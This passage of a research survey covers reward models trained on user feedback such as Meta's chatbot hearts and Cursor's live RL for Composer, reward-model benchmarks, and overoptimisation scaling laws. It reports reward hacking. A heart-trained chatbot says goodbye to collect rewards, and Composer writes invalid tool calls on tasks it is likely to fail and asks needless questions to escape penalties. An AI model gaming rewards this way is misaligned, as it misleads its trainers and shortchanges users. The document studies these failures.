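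Real logs would be a harder test. In the most difficult simulation, users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, which is probably far more often than Meta's users send hearts. The method also assumes that every copy means approval, although people sometimes copy an answer to show someone how bad it is. From a log of copies, one can work out only the product of *y* and *t*. Users would copy 30% of answers if they liked 60% and copied half of those, or if they liked 30% and copied them all. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these hidden probabilities are correct.

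### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million messages from Meta AI. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label showing whether the user had sent a heart. Hearts are rare, so the researchers increased the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data. They counted all messages without hearts as negative, which is the shortcut that ImplicitRM tries to avoid. On conversations from after the training period, the model scored a message that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

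Meta then checked whether the scores could predict a whole chatbot's popularity. For each of ten earlier versions, it compared the reward model's average score for that version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

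For the main experiment, Meta trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each copy repeatedly wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best one. A helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. The heart reward model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the copy. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the three copies, and each copy answered at least a million prompts.

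| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Helpfulness is measured in Bradley-Terry scores, which have no meaningful zero, so the differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages. If every answer had lost 0.25 points, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the answers from the version with the highest heart weight about 44% of the time.

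The 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks. Its p-value is 0.034, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the significance test treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who likes sending hearts may send dozens, so a million prompts carry less information than they would if each came from a different person. If this clustering doubled the variance, the p-value would rise to about 0.13, though the 28% increase would still be clearly significant.

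The extra hearts came mainly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the penalty.

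The farewells arose because many users send a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The user may have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the last message. The policy could then raise its score by writing a farewell, even if the conversation had gone badly or wasn't over.

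One user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another typed gibberish several times, and the version with the higher heart weight said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many answers with a question. Han and colleagues found the repeated farewells only at the higher weight, and they consider testing several weights a practical way to limit the problem. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in reply to a greeting.

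### Learning from the next message

A written complaint contains more information than an emoji, but it needs interpreting. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to read the user's next message and grade their satisfaction with the previous answer on a five-step scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The model had to choose the neutral middle grade unless there was strong evidence of an opinion.

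Peng and colleagues then made two corrections to the labels. If a neutral message came within two turns of a positive one on a similar topic, they counted it as positive, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels as a result. They discarded the remaining neutral messages and used the resulting set of about 186,000 examples to train reward models, called WildReward, with an ordinal loss.

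The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward did better than older reward models on tests where a polished style can hide an error, but worse on some others, including one based on human preferences. The older reward models were also built on older language models, so the gains may not come entirely from the user feedback. When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to choose pairs for online DPO, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. An older reward model trained on preference pairs raised it to 60.4.

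Peng and colleagues built pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other. At every size they tried, the reward model trained on data from more users was more accurate, plausibly because one person's habits, such as complaining about every long answer, then have less influence on the score.

The 572 corrected refusals were only 0.3% of the data, but they made the reward model much safer and also somewhat too likely to prefer refusals. On harmful prompts, where it should prefer a refusal, the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy was 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, its accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them.

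Researchers disagree on whether a follow-up question is positive or negative feedback. Peng and colleagues count a related question as positive, because it suggests that the user is engaged. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative, such as asking the model to label an axis it left blank. This is partly why they found feedback in more than half of the later messages they labelled by hand, compared with 18% in Peng and colleagues' sample. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini sort messages into positive, negative and no feedback, but its labels matched theirs only 55% of the time.

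Liu and colleagues also tested several ways of training on the feedback. The simplest raised the probability of answers that drew praise and lowered the probability of those that drew complaints. In the others, two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, learned to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer requests from real users.

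| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints used directly | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, with GPT-4o-mini shown the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

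Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on short questions but much worse results on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write long requests already say what they want, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow their instructions less closely. On WildBench, random prompts worked better than prompts chosen because users had complained, and most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

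These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' gains. Liu and colleagues trained their models on answers to the logged prompts, while WildReward learned to score answers in general and then scored new answers to other prompts. In Liu and colleagues' approach, a misread complaint produces one bad training answer, but a reward model may average out the error over many similar examples.

Other methods use complaints without a reward model. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a labelled version of WildChat in which about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In each preference pair, the rejected answer was the one that drew the complaint, and the chosen answer was a new one that the current policy generated with the complaint as input. *DRIFT* trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, then repeated the process with the updated policy.

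Training a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer its new answers over ones users had complained about raised its WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Using answers from the few conversations with satisfied users as the preferred ones instead lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. Nobody checked whether the new answers were better than the ones they replaced. The method worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's ratings replaced users' complaints. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pairing new answers with weaker old ones, regardless of who judged the old ones weak.

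Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, extract a signal for each token. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. The program calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, with and without the objection in the prompt. The token's advantage is

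ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

If the objection lowers an explanatory word's probability from 50% to 10%, the word's advantage is −1.61, and training makes it less likely. The "yes" keeps its probability, so it isn't penalized. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method depends on the model already understanding what the user meant, and an unreasonable objection can change the probabilities as easily as a fair one.

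Logged conversations can also be used to train simulated users, whose ratings then serve as the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on real logs to imitate users and rate the assistant at every turn. In reinforcement learning, these ratings worked as well as those from an external judge and cut the computation by more than half. The simulators also rate turns where a real user would have stayed silent, though those ratings are only guesses.

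### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on users' behaviour because it considers simulated users less accurate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor releases a checkpoint, collects billions of tokens of user interactions with it, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the current policy. Jackson and colleagues describe reward signals and a reward function, but no separate reward model.

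Programmers' behaviour provides clearer signals than most chat does. If they keep an edit, it was probably useful. Composer usually gets this feedback within an hour. In a test against the previous version of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable the two smaller changes are.

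Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, which it has to write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

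The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question and writing no code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward function.

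Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect, because people trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats. This probably holds for tricks that annoy programmers, but the argument is weaker for tricks that users like or don't notice, such as writing code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Cursor discovered the problem with the clarifying questions through its own monitoring.

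Training on live users supplements simulated training rather than replacing it. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version's large-scale reinforcement learning used simulated coding sessions and rewarded correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice.

### What users have agreed to

The people whose reactions became training data gave different kinds of permission. WildChat's users opted in to sharing their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

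Meta's heart study relied on the platform's terms of service. Han and colleagues report that they analysed conversations with identifying details removed, and that an internal review board judged the risk to be minimal. They don't report separately asking users for permission to train a model on their heart reactions. Someone who sends a heart to end a conversation may not realise that it will be used as a training label.

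Removing names gives only partial protection, because people reveal a lot about themselves in what they write. Hearts are most common in personal writing and emotional conversations, so some of the most useful examples for Meta's reward model are also among the most private. Gooding and Grefenstette call their measurements of conversational rhythm privacy-preserving, because the reward model doesn't need the text. But a computer still has to process the text to calculate how similar one turn is to the next, so users have to trust whoever runs that step.

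## Can tests on fixed answers show whether a reward model will train well?

Tests on fixed answers can show that a reward model is bad, and they predict fairly well how it will do at picking the best of several answers. They are much worse at predicting which of several decent reward models will produce the best policy in reinforcement learning. The result of that training also depends on what the policy writes, which mistakes the reward model makes, and how far apart it scores good and bad answers.

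### How the benchmarks work

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with a better answer and one or more worse ones that researchers have fixed in advance. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the better answer scores highest. The size of the gap doesn't affect accuracy, so scoring the panicking presenter's warm answer 1.2 and the blunt one 1.1 counts the same as scoring them 12 and −9. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy.

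The first widely used benchmark of this kind was *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, with two answers each. Some pairs contain a working program and a buggy one, and others test whether the reward model prefers a refusal only when refusing is appropriate.

RM-Bench, from the same year, tests whether a polished style can hide an error. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For the chat prompts, the wrong answers are good answers with factual errors inserted. Each prompt has three right answers and three wrong ones, and each set has a short answer, a longer one, and a longer one with formatting. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard comparisons, and the right answer does in the three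 easy ones. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would get all the easy comparisons right and all the hard ones wrong.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger benchmark called PPE. One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers that people compared on LMArena. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which mechanical checks mark as right or wrong. The paper also compared benchmark scores with the results of training policies on the reward models. It found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies.

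*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has one right answer and three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two answers. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions people had typed to chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

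A sixth category, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Few other benchmark tests consider the size of score gaps.

The next table lists the highest scores in several 2026 comparisons. The RewardBench figure is from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested mostly older and smaller models. The PPE figure is from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are from *Skill-RM* (2026).

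| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | 93.8% |
| RM-Bench | Pick the right answer whatever its style | 50% | 92.8% |
| PPE, human votes | Predict which answer a person chose | 50% | 69.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the right answer from four | 25% | 85.0% |

People often disagree about the answers in PPE's first part, so no reward model could score 100% there. The reward model that scored 93.8% on RewardBench scored only 67.3% on RM-Bench, which suggests that style caused errors that RewardBench did not detect. Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, has the highest RM-Bench score in this table. It scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, less than a percentage point behind the leader, a 27-billion-parameter judge.

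Published scores aren't always comparable, even on the same benchmark. Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers in RewardBench 2 into three pairs and left out the ties. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 93.4% on these pairs. If its errors on the three pairs were independent, it would pick the right answer out of four only about 81% of the time.

### Test answers and the policy's answers

During training, a reward model scores whatever the policy writes, which may be quite unlike the answers in a benchmark. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They used an existing reward model instead of human judgement as the "true" reward, and trained new reward models on its preferences. They varied the share of training pairs written by the policy from none to all, and took the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers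 by many models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training pairs from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Half from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| True reward, flattened | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback answers would rank the first reward model above the third, although the first was the worst of the five at judging the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

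### Correct order, but too little separation

The last column of the table measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a particular policy tends to give. If all the usual answers score nearly the same, every advantage (the gap between an answer's score and the policy's average) is close to zero. The policy then barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

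Suppose that a policy is equally likely to give any of four answers, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00 | −0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.01 | −0.6 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| D | 3 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

Reward model P orders all six pairs correctly. Q reverses A and B, so its accuracy is 83%. But P's scores have a variance of only 0.000125, compared with 0.30 for Q's. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer, the initial gradient for each number is the answer's probability times its advantage. For answer D, this is about 0.004 with P (0.25 × 0.015) and 0.2 with Q (0.25 × 0.8). Counting all four answers, the average true quality initially rises 44 times as fast with Q as with P.

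Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training for language models in general. They derived a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. They also proved that the same reward model can be better for one policy than for another, because it may give clearly different scores to the first policy's usual answers but nearly equal scores to the second's.

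Their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy agreed with the theory. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's answers it was −0.28, and for a combination of variance and accuracy it was 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, and the researchers had deliberately reduced the variance of one, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold for other sets of reward models. Training on some inaccurate reward models initially raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

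Multiplying P's scores by 50 would fix the example, as would dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. But Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so a difference in units doesn't explain their results. Rescaling also enlarges any noise in the scores.

High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models. The one with the highest variance with every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

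### Which mistakes matter

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors hardly affect training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), the same research group showed that a wrong score usually does little harm if the policy almost never gives that answer. The same is true if the score is below the policy's average score, because training then makes the answer less likely anyway.

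A wrong score can even help training. Suppose an excellent answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 40%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.26. Training pushes each answer's probability up or down in proportion to that probability times the difference between the answer's reward and the average. This push is about 0.013 for the excellent answer and 0.42 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves towards the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the push on it becomes slightly negative, and the excellent answer gains probability straight away.

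Shang and colleagues used this to design a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

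Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though the reward it received kept rising. On the HelpSteer3 pairs that each judge got right, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match the reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

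Across the judges the researchers trained with, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.22–0.38 with the policy's results. Requiring both a correct verdict and sound reasons raised the correlation to 0.92–0.96, but the set of judges was small and included some that the researchers had trained to do well on the stricter measure. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had comparable accuracy, but o3-mini gave only about half as many of the human labellers' reasons as o3 did.

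### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether the judges that do best on fixed pairs also train the best policies. They used creative writing, where no program can check whether a story is good.

The researchers first trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. Its judgments then replaced human opinion as the gold standard. The researchers used it to relabel about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories and trained smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those pairs. All the models, including the policies, came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

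There were two versions of the judge at each size. The reasoning judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained using GRPO, with a reward for matching the gold label. The direct judge wrote only its verdict and was trained on the gold labels by supervised fine-tuning. On held-out pairs, the reasoning judge was more accurate at every size.

The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers dropped the pair. Every ten steps, they saved a set of the policy's stories for the gold judge to compare with other stories. They converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows how far the best rating from training with the direct judge exceeded the best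 rating from training with the reasoning judge.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Direct judge's lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
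| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and its lead was distinguishable from zero in five. Its policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for the reasoning judge's policies.

Higher accuracy didn't always mean a better policy, even among saved versions of the same judge. The researchers trained policies with saved versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge gave the best result, but among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one slightly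 outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

The study doesn't show that writing out reasoning makes a judge a worse trainer. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the cause could be GRPO, the reasoning, or both. The gold standard was a learned model that gave direct verdicts, and it and the direct judges may both have favored qualities that people don't. It had also learned from pairs of human-written stories, so its verdicts on the policies' increasingly unusual stories may be less reliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line, which readers would probably dislike after seeing a few.

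A follow-up with a different, larger Qwen3 judge was inconclusive. It compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two settings and preferred the direct judge's policy 42 times, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42–63%. No human readers judged the stories. The original result is still good evidence that accuracy can fail to predict training value by a given standard, because the same gold judge labelled the accuracy test and rated the policies.

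### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of reward models. For best-of-N, Tülu 3's supervised model generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its best-of-N results was 0.87. This strong correlation makes sense because best-of-N, like the benchmark, depends almost entirely on the order of the scores.

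For reinforcement learning, they trained the same model by PPO with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the last column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 decent ones, from the policy's own family and similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
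| 3 poor ones, from the same family and similar prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same family, but different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark correctly identified the poor reward models. Among the nine decent ones, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference after PPO. The three built from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but they barely improved the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B are both versions of the same pretrained model, so sharing a pretrained model wasn't enough. The reward model worked best when it started from the same line of post-trained models as the policy.

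The Llama-based reward models also scored highly on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, so a developer couldn't have predicted this from those benchmarks either. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend training a reward model from one's own model, using the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model. Their evidence comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Nvidia, for instance, trained Nemotron 3 Nano successfully with a much larger judge built from Qwen.

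### How developers can use benchmarks sensibly

A benchmark is a good first filter for reward models. Running RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, far less than a reinforcement learning run. Some of the worst reward models in the PPO experiment had learned from deliberately reversed labels, and the benchmark would also reveal the same mistake made by accident. Separate scores for each skill also help developers choose training data. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, one training set improved judgements of safety and relevance, another improved judgements of factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score.

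Developers can also make the benchmark closer to how the reward model will be used. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. A developer who knows which policy will be trained can sample its answers, have people label a few hundred pairs, and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. The same samples show whether the reward model gives clearly different scores to the policy's usual answers. This costs more than using a public benchmark, and the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes.

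A developer can directly test how a reward model and a policy interact by doing short training runs with the few best candidates. The developer needs to judge the results by a standard other than the reward model, and at more than one point in training. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge led a policy trained with an off-the-shelf one by 163 Elo points at step 450, then trailed it by 41 points ten steps later.

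Live tests can catch problems that labelled pairs and small trials miss, such as the premature goodbyes of Meta's heart-trained chatbots.

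## What happens when a model is trained too hard against its reward model?

The policy's answers improve at first, then get worse even as the reward model keeps giving them higher scores. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and they detect it by comparing the reward model's score (the proxy reward) with a better standard (the gold reward). The decline follows a fairly regular curve. Larger reward models and more ratings delay it, but each extra rating helps less than the one before.

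### How choosing high scores selects errors

Suppose that an answer's score is its true value plus an error. Among the policy's answers to one prompt, let the true values and the errors each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of each other. An answer that scores 4 is then worth only 2 on average, because errors cause half of the variation in scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is

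expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

With errors like these, harder selection still raises the true value of the chosen answer, but more slowly than its score. Answers get worse only if some errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as a set of impressive but invented references. That answer scores 10, but its true value is −3. The table shows what best-of-N then selects.

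| N | Chance of choosing an overrated answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −1.1 |

A developer who checked this reward model on 200 ordinary answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no overrated answers. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse than best-of-N does. After the policy writes an overrated answer, the update makes the policy more likely to write similar ones, which increases its reward.

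The reward model is most likely to make large errors on answers unlike those the raters saw. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than anyone wants.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human ratings would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

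The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and count the starting policy's gold reward as zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The two constants depend on the reward model and the method. α describes the early gains, and β describes how much the reward model's faults reduce them. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-N would peak at *d* = 2 with a gain of 1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 4 the gain would be back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

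Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it by extending the experiment to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could diverge further from its starting point before its answers got worse. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A single pass through four times as much data improved results substantially, but four passes through the same data were no better than one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

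The result for the KL penalty was more surprising, because developers use this penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that, at a given divergence from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, limiting only how far the policy moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

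A divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, their curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked higher.

The main weakness of the experiment is its gold standard. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, and gold reward would not fall if the policy exploited an error they shared. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. If labellers favour a confident tone, training can go wrong even when the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

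### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO trains on preference pairs directly, so it has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of β (here the weight on divergence, not Gao's constant). They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

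Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the settings allowed a lot of divergence, the policies usually performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic curve in *d* did about as well.

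Overoptimisation in DPO may have a different cause from overoptimisation in ordinary RLHF. Preference pairs cover only a tiny share of possible answers, and the DPO loss does not determine what happens to the probability of the others. Long summaries were one symptom, but the policies still overoptimised with a correction for length, and the correction may have made the problem worse.

### How much more data helps

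Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(*K*, log *M*).

The reasoning starts with a simple selection problem. If the true values of *n* answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of them is about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the average. So the gain depends on how many answers the policy can effectively choose from, and two things limit that number. A divergence of *K* allows the policy to concentrate on roughly the best of e^*K* answers. And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so they provide no information about which of the remaining answers are good. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain.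 Aouad and colleagues proved that no method can exceed

gain = σ√(2 min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also showed that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit, even if raters make random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind.

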